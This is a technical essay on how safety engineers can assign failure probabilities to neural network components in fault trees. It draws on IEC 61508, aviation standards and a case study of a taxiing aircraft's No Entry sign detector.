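# Assigning failure probabilities to neural network components in fault trees

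## Fault trees, failure rates and the neural network as a component

Fault tree analysis is a method for working out how a system can fail and how probable the failure is. The analyst picks one unwanted event, such as a sprinkler system delivering no water, and traces its possible causes down to events simple enough to be given their own probabilities. According to Lundteigen's *Reliability and Safety Analysis* (2026), Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced the method in 1962 to assess the Minuteman missile system. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power, car making and the process industries now use it routinely to check designs and find the causes of past failures.

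The probabilities at the bottom of a fault tree have mostly been for hardware such as valves, pumps, sensors and relays. Many copies of the same valve are in service, so analysts can estimate its failure rate by counting how many break. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote, and it has no comparable failure count. It doesn't wear out, and it repeats a mistake whenever it gets the same input. An analyst whose system contains a network must still assign it a failure probability.

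### How a fault tree works

The top event is the unwanted event at the head of the tree. Basic events are the events at its base, to which the analyst assigns probabilities without breaking them down further. Gates connect the levels. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur, and the event above an OR gate occurs if at least one event below it occurs. The event above a voting gate occurs if at least k of the n events below it occur.

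Lundteigen's example is a fire-water system. Two pumps driven by one engine draw on one water source, and a valve opens when the pressure in the sprinkler pipes drops. The system fails if the valve, the engine, the pressure sensor or its controller fails, or if a shared cause disables both pumps. Any one of these events is enough, so they are inputs to an OR gate. The pumps can also fail separately, but both must fail for the system to fail, so those two basic events are inputs to an AND gate, whose output feeds the OR gate.

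A minimal cut set is a smallest set of basic events that together bring about the top event. The fire-water system has six minimal cut sets. Five contain a single event, and the sixth is the pair of separate pump failures. A stuck valve plus a dead sensor would also stop the water, but that set isn't minimal, because the stuck valve does it alone. Engineers often find the list of minimal cut sets useful before they have any numbers, since every single-event set marks a point with no backup.

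The arithmetic is short if the basic events are independent. The probability of a cut set, $Q_j$, is the product of the probabilities of its events, and the probability of the top event is approximately

$$Q_0 \approx 1 - \prod_j (1 - Q_j)$$

which for small probabilities is close to the plain sum of the $Q_j$. Suppose, with invented figures, that each pump fails one time in 100 and each of the five single events happens one time in 1,000. The pump pair contributes 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, the single events contribute about 0.005, and the top event comes out at 0.0051. Better pumps would barely change it.

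Voting gates work the same way with more terms. Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga (2021), in *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams*, give the example of a container with three compression seals, each of which fails with probability $p = 10^{-3}$. The probability that at least two fail is $3p^2(1-p) + p^3$, or about three in a million.

All of these multiplications assume that failures are independent, which, as Jimenez-Roa and colleagues note, is not always true of real systems. If one bad batch of bearings caused every pump failure, the two pumps would fail together, with a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.0001. Shared causes can dominate the result even in ordinary calculations. Lundteigen calculates the probability that a shutdown function with three sensors, one logic unit and two valves fails when it is needed. If all failures are independent, the probability is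 about 0.00075. If 5% of sensor failures and 10% of valve failures have a shared cause, it rises to 0.0022, about three times as high.

A tree is also limited in scope. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) states that a fault tree covers one top event and only the faults that the analyst judges realistic, not everything that can go wrong. Omitting a cause because nobody thought of it in effect assigns it a probability of zero.

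### Where the hardware numbers come from

Basic events for hardware usually start from a failure rate, written λ: the expected number of failures per unit of time. The standard model holds λ constant, so that the probability of a failure by time t is

$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

If λ is one failure per 10,000 hours, a component has a 95% chance of surviving its first 500 hours. If it does, it has the same chance of surviving the next 500, because a constant rate assumes that components don't age. This assumption fails over a whole lifetime, since manufacturing defects cause extra failures early on and wear causes extra failures at the end. The constant rate is meant for the period in between, when the failure rate is roughly flat. Lundteigen considers it reasonable for electronics. Mechanical parts degrade more, so their operators recalculate the rate at intervals.

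A fault tree sometimes needs a component's probability of failure on demand rather than its failure rate. A demand is one occasion on which the component must respond correctly, and the probability of failure on demand is the probability that it fails on a demand drawn at random from its use. For example, a shutdown valve may sit open for a year, and if it seizes, nobody finds out until the next test or emergency. If the valve has failure rate λ and technicians test it every τ hours, the average probability that it has already seized when a demand occurs is about λτ/2. A rate of one failure per million hours and a yearly test give a probability of 0.0044.

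A failure rate is measured per hour, while a probability of failure on demand has no units and must be multiplied by the demand rate (the number of demands per hour) to give a frequency of failures. An analyst who enters one where the tree needs the other gets an answer that is wrong by a factor of the demand rate.

Engineers take λ from manufacturers' certificates, industry handbooks that pool experience across many plants, part-by-part analysis of the device, or their own records. To estimate it from records, they divide the number of failures by the total operating hours. In Lundteigen's example, 35 valves over three years produced one hidden dangerous failure, so the estimate is 1/(35 × 3 × 8,760), or 1.1 per million hours. One failure is weak evidence, and the upper end of the 70% confidence interval is 3.67 per million hours, more than three times the estimate. Engineers can also combine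 the new count with earlier knowledge. If that knowledge is equivalent to four failures in two million hours, the combined estimate is 1.7 per million hours.

These numbers are less certain than they look in a table. For one common pressure transmitter, the manufacturer's certificate gives 32 to 41 hidden dangerous failures per billion hours. The handbook figure for pressure transmitters in general is 2,000, roughly 50 to 60 times as many. Lundteigen attributes the gap to manufacturers, who often leave out failures caused by installation and use and hear little from customers after the guarantee expires. It would be unfair to require a more precise failure rate for a neural network than is available for a pressure transmitter.

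### Which failures the standards count

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions. It divides failures by cause. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from physical degradation, such as corrosion, fatigue or a capacitor drying out. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation. Software bugs cause systematic failures, and so does installing a working smoke detector in the wrong corner, where it will miss fires.

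The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. Each level has a range for the probability of failure on demand, which applies to functions that face at most one demand a year, and a range for dangerous failures per hour, which applies to functions that face more.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |
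| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |

The valve with the yearly test, at 0.0044, would fall in the SIL 2 band.

The calculation that an engineer compares with these bands includes only random failures. Systematic failures are not quantified. Developers instead address them through prescribed methods, reviews and independent assessment, with more rigour required at higher levels. According to exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures*, the standards committee reasoned that a change of design or procedure would permanently eliminate a systematic failure, so there would be no recurring failures to count.

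exida, a consultancy and certification body, thinks this was a mistake. Fixes don't always work, and the circumstances that expose a design fault often turn up in what looks like random order, so the same mathematics can describe them. exida also found that companies read the two definitions in completely different ways. Some class most of their failures as systematic, which takes those failures out of the statistics even though they disabled a safety device. Its advice is to count everything. Lundteigen describes practice as already close to that: most failures that turn up in operation have systematic causes, and the only ones an analyst may leave out of the rate are those with a complete and proven fix. So a good many systematic failures have been inside hardware failure rates all along.

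Civil aviation makes the same distinction between hardware and software. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that hardware receives a quantitative safety objective, an upper limit on the average probability of a harmful event, while software receives a development assurance level, which sets how rigorous its development must be. Both depend on the severity of the consequences. The guidelines for airborne software deliberately leave out failure probability.

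A neural network is software, so on a plain reading it would be subject to development-process requirements and have no assigned failure probability, though whether this division fits neural networks is debatable. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. In February 2025, the International Electrotechnical Commission circulated a draft of new definitions for a third edition. The draft, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds terms for artificial intelligence as a class of software technology. The third edition is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page.

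### What a trained network does at run time

A trained network is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. For a network that works on images, the input is a grid of pixel values. The software multiplies these values by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, and repeats this through a series of layers. The last layer produces the answer, such as a box around a sign and a label for it. Training adjusts the weights until the answers on a large set of examples are mostly right.

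In the systems considered here, the developers then freeze the weights. As Pai explains, the network is deterministic from that point, so the same image always produces the same output, whether right or wrong. A plain feedforward network, in which data pass through the layers in one direction only, also keeps no memory of earlier images. Its errors come from imperfect generalisation, which means that the function that fits the training examples gives wrong answers on some inputs outside the training set.

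How often a neural network fails depends on the inputs it receives. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the system has to work, such as taxiing at paved airports by day in no more than moderate rain. The operational profile is how often each kind of input or condition occurs in actual use. Two airlines could operate within the same ODD but have very different profiles if one of them mostly serves rainy airports.

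Developers nearly always have a held-out test error, which is the share of errors the network makes on labelled data kept out of training. Errors on the training data are a poor guide because training adjusted the weights to fit those data. If the network gets 50 of 1,000 held-out images wrong, its held-out test error is 5%. This figure describes the mix of images that the developers collected, which may not resemble the operational profile.

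### The sign detector

The running example from here on is Pai's revision of a case study from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). An aircraft is taxiing at up to 30 knots and must keep out of areas marked by No Entry signs, such as a taxiway reserved for traffic in a given direction. The pilots watch for these signs themselves, and the system is a second layer of protection that alerts them in case their attention is elsewhere. It can also apply the brakes, but Pai analyses only the alert.

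A pre-processing step turns video from a forward-facing camera into a sequence of images in the format used to train the network. The network, a deep convolutional network (a type common in image recognition), checks each image separately for a No Entry sign. A fixed rule then counts the detections in a set number of consecutive results and confirms the sign if there are enough, in any order. The confirmation goes to the braking controller, which sends an alert to the flight warning system in the cockpit. Pai treats the pre-processing, the network and the confirmation rule as one machine-learnt component, so missing the sign in a single image is not in itself a failure of the component.

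The top event of Pai's fault tree is a malfunction of the alert, which covers both an alert without cause and a missing alert. Pai separates a missing alert from a loss of the alert function, two events that the original study had combined. The distinction matters for a neural network because an alert can be missing even when all the equipment is powered and working.

The events below the top event are a malfunction of the cockpit indication, a malfunction of the braking controller and a collective entry for other random hardware failures. Following recommended practice, Pai leaves out logic errors in the conventional software. The controller also malfunctions if its input is wrong, so the tree includes a malfunction of the network as a basic event, labelled SgnDetMalfn. In this event, the network confirms a sign that isn't there or fails to confirm one that is. Pai concentrates on the failure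 to confirm.

The analyst has to assign a probability to the event SgnDetMalfn. The system has a single channel with no backup, so this event is a minimal cut set by itself, and its probability passes almost unchanged to the top event. Pai acknowledges that including the event in the tree is unconventional, since it represents insufficient performance rather than a random hardware failure.

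## Deciding whether a neural network has a failure probability

The analyst has to know that SgnDetMalfn can have a probability before estimating it, and aviation specialists disagree about whether it can. Committees at SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation equipment standards, are jointly writing a process standard for aircraft products that contain machine learning. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, Pai (2023) asked the members of the System Safety mailing list whether a machine-learnt model has failure modes and failure rates. Pai wrote that the topic was already controversial in the committees, with the same two camps that form over conventional software. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, had accepted both concepts for machine-learnt models, and Pai thought this contradicted its position that software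 has neither.

The SystemSafety mailing list's *August 2023 Archives by date* (2023) lists 25 messages, none of them a reply under that subject. List members had already argued over the question in 2015 and 2019, and two engineers debated it in a journal in 2022. The committees released a draft of the standard for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *WG 114* page lists a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

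### Why the errors look systematic

The argument against assigning a failure probability is that a frozen network is deterministic and always responds to a given image in the same way. Its errors therefore look like systematic failures in the IEC sense, and safety engineers don't assign probabilities to those. On this view, the analyst can assess only whether the developers followed a rigorous enough process.

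Not everyone accepts that neural networks are deterministic. EUROCAE attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems on its committee page. Ladkin (2019), in *Failure Modes in ML*, doubted that anyone could determine the effect of rounding errors over trillions of calculations. But a processor that does the same operations in the same order rounds the same way every time. Some parallel processors do vary the order, so the last digits can differ between runs, but this would change the classification only of an image on which the network was nearly undecided. Models that sample their outputs can produce different outputs from the same input. For a frozen image classifier, determinism is a good approximation, and an engineer can check it by running the same recordings twice.

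A better objection concerns the rest of the IEC definition, which requires that a change of design, process or documentation can remove the cause. In *Failure Modes in ML*, Hunter (2019) thought it too early to dismiss machine-learning failures as merely systematic. Hunter accepted that they have causes in the learning process, the environment and the data, but asked whether a modification could eliminate them. A programmer can find the faulty line behind an ordinary bug and rewrite it. Developers can retrain a network on more images of glare, which will probably reduce its errors in glare, but they can't identify the weight that caused a particular miss, and the retrained network may make new errors elsewhere. The standards committee did not count systematic failures because a fix would end them for good, which is a weak reason to exclude the failures of networks.

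Aviation's refusal to use failure probabilities for software also has a narrower basis than people often assume. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), which opposes software failure rates, cites a warning in the aviation guideline DO-178C that a development level doesn't give software a failure rate. The guideline's stated reason is that methods for predicting reliability from development metrics, such as program structure or the rate at which testers find defects, hadn't given trustworthy results. That reason doesn't apply to counting failures on representative inputs. Littlewood (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, suspected that the real reason was feasibility, since engineers could measure a failure rate, but the result would fall far short of the roughly one failure in 100 million hours that aviation needs.

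Daniels and Tudor write that in nearly 30 years nobody has attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software that was developed under this guideline and failed to implement its requirements correctly. But the process works by finding and correcting errors until the program matches its requirements, and a network that misses 5% of held-out images has known errors that nobody can correct one by one. Daniels and Tudor also remark that an engineer who wants a reliability figure for software can only be told "1" or "0". The network's reliability certainly isn't 1, but an analyst who leaves its failure out of the fault tree is calculating as if it were.

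### Where the randomness comes from

Littlewood answered the determinism argument with a passage first written thirty years earlier. Littlewood agreed that programs repeat their failures, but argued that nobody knows when the outside world will next produce the circumstances that cause one. Failures therefore occur at random even though the program contains no randomness, and probability is the only available way to quantify that uncertainty.

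Schäbe made the same point about hardware in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure* (2025). If a design error leaves a device unable to withstand a temperature within its specification, the device works until the weather produces that temperature, which happens at a random time. A systematic failure can therefore occur at a random time. The determinism argument is wrong because the IEC terms distinguish degradation from design error and do not describe when failures occur.

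Pai turns this into a definition. Let f be the function that the frozen network computes, let X be the set of possible inputs, and let $\Pr_X(\mathbf{x})$ be the probability that input x occurs in use. Let y be the correct output for x, and let the error indicator $\mathbf{1}_f(\mathbf{x})$ be 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. The failure probability is

$$\Pr(f(\mathbf{x}) \neq \mathbf{y}) = \sum_{\mathbf{x} \in X} \mathbf{1}_f(\mathbf{x}) \, \Pr\nolimits_X(\mathbf{x})$$

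The failure probability is the share of use that falls on inputs the network gets wrong, or equivalently the long-run share of wrong answers. Because the network is deterministic, the indicator is always 0 or 1, and all the randomness comes from the operational profile, $\Pr_X$. Machine-learning textbooks have long used the same quantity under names such as "true error".

Suppose, with invented figures, that the sign detector only ever receives four images, and that two airports produce them in different proportions.

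| Image of a No Entry sign | Network's response | Share at airport A | Share at airport B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In clear daylight | Detects | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| In rain | Detects | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Against a low sun | Misses | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Partly covered by snow | Misses | 0.02 | 0.01 |

At airport A the network's failure probability is 0 × 0.85 + 0 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.08 + 1 × 0.02 = 0.10. The same calculation for the same network at airport B gives 0.03. A second network that misses only the image in rain has a failure probability of 0.05 at A, half the first network's, and 0.57 at B, nineteen times the first network's. Which network is more reliable therefore depends on the airport. A failure probability describes a network under a particular operational profile, so a supplier's figure is incomplete without that profile.

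A real condition such as "in rain" covers an enormous number of images. The network gets some right and others wrong, so each condition has an error rate between 0 and 1. The formula still applies image by image.

This definition is not specific to neural networks. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, had already given it for any program whose output depends only on its input. Their set of inputs includes anomalous data that faults elsewhere in the system might produce, whereas Pai assumes that the camera works and that no data are corrupted in transit. An analyst who uses Pai's number therefore has to add a separate basic event for garbled images, or the fault tree will omit them.

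*Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) gives the example of a healthy man of 60 who is about to take two steps forward. The question of how likely he is to die has no useful answer until his location is specified. On the parapet of a 50-storey building, the probability is close to 1. At a tram stop, facing the tracks, it depends on how much of the time a tram is too close to stop. On his own lawn, it is the chance of a sudden medical event in those few seconds.

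### Can statistics for software apply to a network?

Daniels and Tudor object mainly to the next step, which is to treat successive executions of a program as a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with two possible outcomes and a constant probability of success. They accept the two outcomes but think the constant probability is usually unwarranted. One of their examples is a program with a counter that wraps around to zero after 65,535. The program works 65,535 times in a row, which would make most testers confident, and fails the next time. Another is a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and failed the next day.

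Ladkin replied that neither example meets the conditions for the method. The analyst must first define a trial, with a known starting state and a definite outcome. In the kind of reactor shutdown device Ladkin describes, engineers reset all memory before each trial, so no counter can carry over. In the leap year example, the date is an input to the program, so a record without a 29 February supports no conclusion about how the program handles that date. Ladkin concludes that poor results from misapplying a technique don't show that the technique itself is flawed. The two sides disagree less than their language suggests, since both accept that engineers can't simply look up the required number of failure-free hours in IEC 61508 and declare their software reliable.

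This argument is weaker against a feedforward network than against most software. The network keeps no memory between images, so it has no counter to overflow, and Daniels and Tudor concede that a constant failure probability might be a fair assumption for simple logic without internal state. The sign detector's confirmation rule does remember recent results. If such a component returns to a defined state between uses, Ladkin and Littlewood count the whole sequence of inputs from one reset to the next as a single input.

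The leap-year example does apply here, however. If engineers test the detector only from March to October, the record may contain no snow, and however long it is, it won't show how the detector performs in January. The same problem affects large fleets. Daniels and Tudor deny that a million copies running for an hour each are equivalent to one copy running for a million hours, while Ladkin sees no difference. For a frozen network without memory, Ladkin is right about the software. But if a million aircraft each taxi for one hour in July, their combined record covers only July conditions.

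Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the future input distribution be identical to the past one, not merely similar. They give the example of software with a maintenance mode in which it no longer does its critical job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and that combination never occurs in the operating history. A new user's inputs match the history except that they occasionally include the combination, and the software fails each time they do.

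They also consider a client who has about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system. Each run, from start-up to shutdown, counts as one input, and no input is likely to recur exactly. They argue that the record is valid only if exactly the same sparse set of inputs occurs in the future, and they don't see how anyone could show that it will. This requirement seems too strict, since taken literally it would rule out any component with a camera, because no two taxi runs produce the same pixels. A pollster doesn't need to interview the same people who will later vote, only people drawn from the same population. Likewise, the past images need only come from the same distribution as the future ones.

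Some claims still hold when the distribution differs slightly. For a fixed network, the failure probability can change by at most the share of use that would have to move to turn one profile into the other. Between airports A and B that share is 0.52, which is why the second network's failure probability could rise from 0.05 to 0.57. If only one input in 1,000 is new, the failure probability rises by at most 0.001, which is negligible for a claim of 0.05 but enough to invalidate a claim of 0.0001. Requiring identical distributions is therefore sensible for very demanding claims, while for modest ones an analyst can work out how much mismatch is tolerable.

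### Charging the errors to the random-failure budget

If the probability is meaningful, it has to count against some limit. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, would count it against the limit for dangerous random failures, which normally covers only hardware. They reason that a machine-learning model is a statistical model fitted to data, much like a straight line fitted to points, so it has some probability of error and its behaviour is predictable only statistically. Part of the limit set by the safety integrity level must therefore be allocated to the model, which leaves less for the hardware.

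Their example is a function at SIL 1, whose probability of failure on demand may not exceed 0.1. They allot 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to the algorithm, which sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. The measurement follows a normal distribution within each group, and the algorithm calls an object "right" if its measurement is above a threshold. Suppose calling a "left" object "right" is dangerous. If the threshold lies 1.96 standard deviations above the mean of the "left" group, the algorithm makes this error on a "left" object with probability α = 0.025.

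That calculation assumes that the mean and the standard deviation are known. In practice the developers estimate both from a sample, so Braband and Schäbe replace the estimates with pessimistic confidence limits. Each limit has a probability γ of being wrong, and they charge this to the budget too:

$$\alpha + 2\gamma = 0.025 + 2 \times 0.0125 = 0.05$$

Uncertainty about the model thus takes up half the algorithm's allowance, even in a problem with one measurement and a known type of distribution. For a network that takes images as input, nobody knows the form of the distribution. Braband and Schäbe don't claim to have solved that case. As a research challenge, they ask what assumptions, checkable in practice, would allow a safety argument for a classifier in a much smaller case, where a set of points in two dimensions falls into two classes.

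Braband and Schäbe's proposal is sound, but they wrongly attribute the dangerous failures to random behaviour of the software itself. Training depends on which examples the developers happened to collect, but a finished and frozen network gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. The randomness comes from its inputs, so a budget for a network covers only copies that work in similar surroundings, whereas a hardware budget can cover every copy of a device in normal service. Braband and Schäbe also require similar surroundings, along with training data that are representative of the environment.

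### Existence, estimation and constancy

People who argue about whether a network "has" a failure probability often disagree about different claims, such as that the probability exists, that somebody can estimate it, or that it stays constant.

A neural network can have a failure probability only if the network is fixed and the analyst has a rule for what counts as a failure and an operational profile. It can have one even if it is deterministic. Ladkin cautions that most statisticians now treat a probability as a number that people assign to a situation under certain rules, and no longer as a property of an object. Saying that the probability exists should therefore mean only that it is well defined. This is enough for a fault tree, because its hardware probabilities exist only in this sense too.

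Estimation requires much more. Engineers need inputs that represent the profile, a way to recognise every failure, and enough trials. Ladkin and Littlewood's rule of thumb is that engineers need about $3 \times 10^x$ demands without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below $10^{-x}$. If the true probability were 0.001, 3,000 demands would all succeed only about one time in 20. Showing the same bound with 99% confidence requires $4.6 \times 10^x$ demands without a failure.

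Whether testing can demonstrate a failure probability depends on how low the claimed probability is. Demonstrating a failure rate below $10^{-8}$ per hour would take 300 million failure-free hours, which supports Littlewood's reading of DO-178C. Pai's limit for the sign detector is far looser, at 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation, because a missing alert has only minor consequences while the pilots are also watching. By the same rule, demonstrating this would take 15,000 taxi operations past a sign without a miss. That would be expensive but not unreasonable, so an argument about flight-critical software doesn't settle whether testing is feasible for a pilot aid.

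The trials also have to be independent, and successive video images of one sign aren't. Pai admits this, but assumes independence when deriving requirements for the network and rules it out only when engineers verify that the network meets them. The network can still have a failure probability when images are correlated, but a thousand images of one sign are much weaker evidence of it than a thousand images of different signs. Statistical evaluation isn't generally accepted even for ordinary safety software. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, wrote that engineers could in theory apply it to machine-learnt software that they can't analyse from the inside, but that it remained controversial.

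A network's failure probability is constant only if the network and its input distribution both stay the same. Freezing the weights keeps the network fixed. Pai argues that the probability is constant, though unknown, while the input distribution is stable, and that analysts should state how long they expect it to remain stable.

Schäbe distinguishes two ways that changed conditions can invalidate a failure probability obtained elsewhere. After some changes, failures still follow a probability law, but a different one. For example, a mechanical part will fail more often under a heavier load than it had in the laboratory, and engineers can measure the new rate. Other changes leave no probability law that applies. Schäbe's examples are a hacker attacking a system and high voltage from a railway's traction supply reaching equipment that can't withstand it and fails at once.

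Schäbe was writing only about hardware, but the distinction is useful for networks. More rain at airport A is like a heavier load because it changes the weights in the sum, and the analyst recalculates. The high-voltage case seems less destructive than Schäbe suggests. If a mechanic fits a camera that delivers images in the wrong format, the network may miss every sign. The old failure probability is then useless, but the analyst can still add "wrong camera fitted" to the tree as an event with its own probability. The analyst can't do this for the hacker, because there is no frequency to use.

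### Tests for a particular case

An analyst who has to use or judge a number can put these questions to whoever supplied it.

1. What counts as one trial, and in what state does the component start? For the sign detector, a trial might be one approach to one sign, starting with no stored detections. If the supplier can't say, the number has no clear meaning.

2. Does the output depend only on the inputs that the supplier has listed? Running the same recordings twice will expose some hidden dependence, though not all of it. Ladkin and Littlewood tell of developers who assured assessors that their software made no use of satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

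3. Which profile does the number assume, and where did the shares come from? The analyst should change the shares within plausible limits and recalculate. If the result moves between 0.03 and 0.10, as it does for the first network above, a single figure for all airports conceals the most important fact about it.

4. Would anyone have noticed a failure? Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect detection of failures, including those that other events mask. This is a serious problem for a backup system. When the sign detector misses a sign, the pilots have usually seen it and stop anyway, so nothing happens and nobody files a report. A clean service record then says more about the pilots than about the detector, unless someone has checked the video.

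5. Is there enough independent evidence for a claim of this size? Three divided by the claimed probability gives the least number of failure-free trials for 95% confidence.

6. Does anyone choose the inputs in order to make the network fail?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the network can't be assigned a single failure probability, whatever the other answers are. An adversarial input is one that somebody has designed or altered to cause an error. Suppose an attacker at airport B discovers that the first network misses signs against a low sun, and shines a lamp into the camera on every approach. If the lamp has the same effect as the sun, the share of such images rises from 0.02 to 1, and the failure probability rises from 0.03 to 1. If the developers retrain the network to cope with lamps, the attacker looks for another weakness. The definition of failure probability requires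 a profile that doesn't depend on which inputs the network gets wrong, but an attacker chooses inputs for that very reason.

Pai excludes adversarial changes to the images by assumption, and suggests treating a network's fragility to disturbed or abnormal inputs as part of its overall error and including such inputs in the operational design domain and the profile. That works for a scratched lens, because maintenance records can show how often lenses get scratched. Ladkin makes the same distinction for software with hidden modes. The usual models already include the failures if the inputs that trigger those modes occur at random, but modelling becomes difficult if they don't.

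Ladkin wrote in the 2019 exchange that attacks have no well-defined probability that anyone could hope to measure, and proposed describing an attack as a series of stages, with a conditional probability of passing from each stage to the next. Those probabilities would still be judgements about a particular attacker, and they would no longer hold once the attacker learned something new. The analyst should therefore state the network's failure probability with the condition "in the absence of attack" and show attack as a separate event, without a probability if nobody can defend one.

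## Defining the event that the probability describes

Developers of a sign detector can easily measure how often the network misses a sign in a single image, but the basic event SgnDetMalfn occurs when an aircraft approaches a No Entry sign and the component never confirms it. To relate the miss rate to the probability of this event, the analyst has to decide which errors are dangerous, choose a unit for counting them, and work out how misses in single images combine into a failure to confirm the sign over the whole approach.

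### Dangerous and harmless errors

A detector can miss something that is there or report something that isn't, and the two errors usually have different consequences. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) sorts the errors of a self-driving car's perception system by their effect on the apparent risk. A Type I error makes a situation look more dangerous than it is, because the system reports a car that doesn't exist or places a real one too close. A Type II error makes the situation look safer, because the system misses a car or places it too far away.

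Many of these errors have no effect on safety. For example, a phantom car two lanes over may not change what the vehicle does. Oboril and colleagues therefore count an error as safety-relevant only if it changes the planning software's decision, so that the car brakes hard for no reason or fails to brake when it should. When one car is following another, a computer can check this in recorded data. A Type II error is safety-relevant if the real distance is below the required safe distance and the perceived distance is above it.

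Whether an error is hazardous also depends on the surroundings. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) defines hazardous errors by the driving scenario in which they occur. In one scenario, a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. If the detector misses an approaching vehicle over several frames (single images of the video), the car may turn into its path. The same misses would be harmless if the approaching vehicle were still far away. An overall accuracy score mixes hazardous and harmless errors, so a failure probability based on it can be too high or too low. It is too low if the network does well on most images but badly on the few where errors are hazardous.

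*Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (Yuhas and Easwaran, 2023) analyses a car's emergency braking with two fault trees, one for failing to brake at an obstacle and one for braking when there is no obstacle. In the basic system, the car fails to brake if the network misses the obstacle or doesn't finish its calculation in time. The paper then adds a second network that detects unfamiliar images and can also trigger the brakes. Now both networks must fail before the car fails to brake at an obstacle, but a false alarm from either one is enough to cause needless braking. A single probability of "network malfunction" would hide this trade-off.

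Pai derives a limit only for the failure to confirm a No Entry sign that is present, and assumes that nothing else in view could be mistaken for one. Pai concedes that leaving out false detections makes the resulting requirements too optimistic. An analyst who uses the derived number should therefore label the event "sign not confirmed" and add a separate event for false confirmation.

### Frames, encounters and hours

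After choosing the dangerous error, the analyst needs a unit for counting it. Developers usually count errors per frame or per object (one frame may contain several objects), but a fault tree needs a probability per demand or a rate per hour. For a camera system, the natural demand is an encounter, such as one with a sign, which spans many successive frames.

Counting errors by frame discards their duration, a limitation that Oboril and colleagues acknowledge in their own model. Over 1,000 frames, a detector has an error rate of 0.5 whether it misses an object once for 500 frames or misses objects 100 times for five frames each, though a car is far more likely to avoid a collision in the second case. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports simulations of a car following another vehicle in which the length of the gaps in detection affected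 collisions much more than the overall frequency of detection did. Even with a low detection frequency, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

Whether the unit is a missed frame or a whole miss can change the final estimate a good deal. Oboril and colleagues ran a detector on 1.4 hours of laser scanner recordings and found three severe misses, lasting 17 frames in total. They counted each missed frame as a miss, which gives 12.1 misses per hour (the paper prints "errors/second", but its division gives a rate per hour). In driving data from German highways, a car spent about 20% of the time in situations where a miss would cause a collision. Multiplying the two, they estimated one severe collision every 1,523 seconds, or about 25 minutes. Counting three misses instead of 17 missed frames would have given one collision every 2.4 hours. They used an academic detector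 to illustrate the method, so neither figure describes a commercial vehicle.

That multiplication also assumes that misses are no more common in dangerous situations than elsewhere. The assumption is doubtful on a wet road, where spray is thickest close behind a lorry. Salay and colleagues avoid it by using conditional probabilities:

$$\Pr(\text{crash}) = \Pr(\text{scenario}) \times \Pr(\text{error pattern} \mid \text{scenario}) \times \Pr(\text{crash} \mid \text{scenario, error pattern})$$

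The error pattern is the sequence of mistakes that makes the vehicle behave dangerously, so the middle term describes an encounter rather than a single frame. The detector's developers can estimate that term from recordings of the scenario, and the first term comes from traffic data.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example of such a pattern for a stopped car ahead. The tracking software loses the car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. The event in the fault tree should therefore be 14 consecutive misses as the vehicle approaches a stopped car.

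The conversion is simpler for the sign detector because analysts can count signs. Civil aviation guidance allows a failure with minor effects up to once in 1,000 flight hours. Pai adopts a safety assessment from Dmitriev and colleagues that allots missed signs a probability of 4 in 10,000 per flight. The assessment assumes two No Entry signs per four-hour flight.

| Unit | Permitted misses | Calculation |
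| --- | --- | --- |
| Per flight | 0.0004 | Allotted by the fault tree |
| Per sign | 0.0002 | Divided by two signs per flight |
| Per flight hour | 0.0001 | Per-flight figure divided by four hours |

The table, read from the bottom up, shows how an analyst would use a demand rate. Two signs in four hours is half a sign per hour, and multiplying 0.5 by the miss probability of 0.0002 gives 0.0001 missed signs per flight hour. At an airline whose aircraft pass six signs per flight, the same detector would miss three times as many signs per hour.

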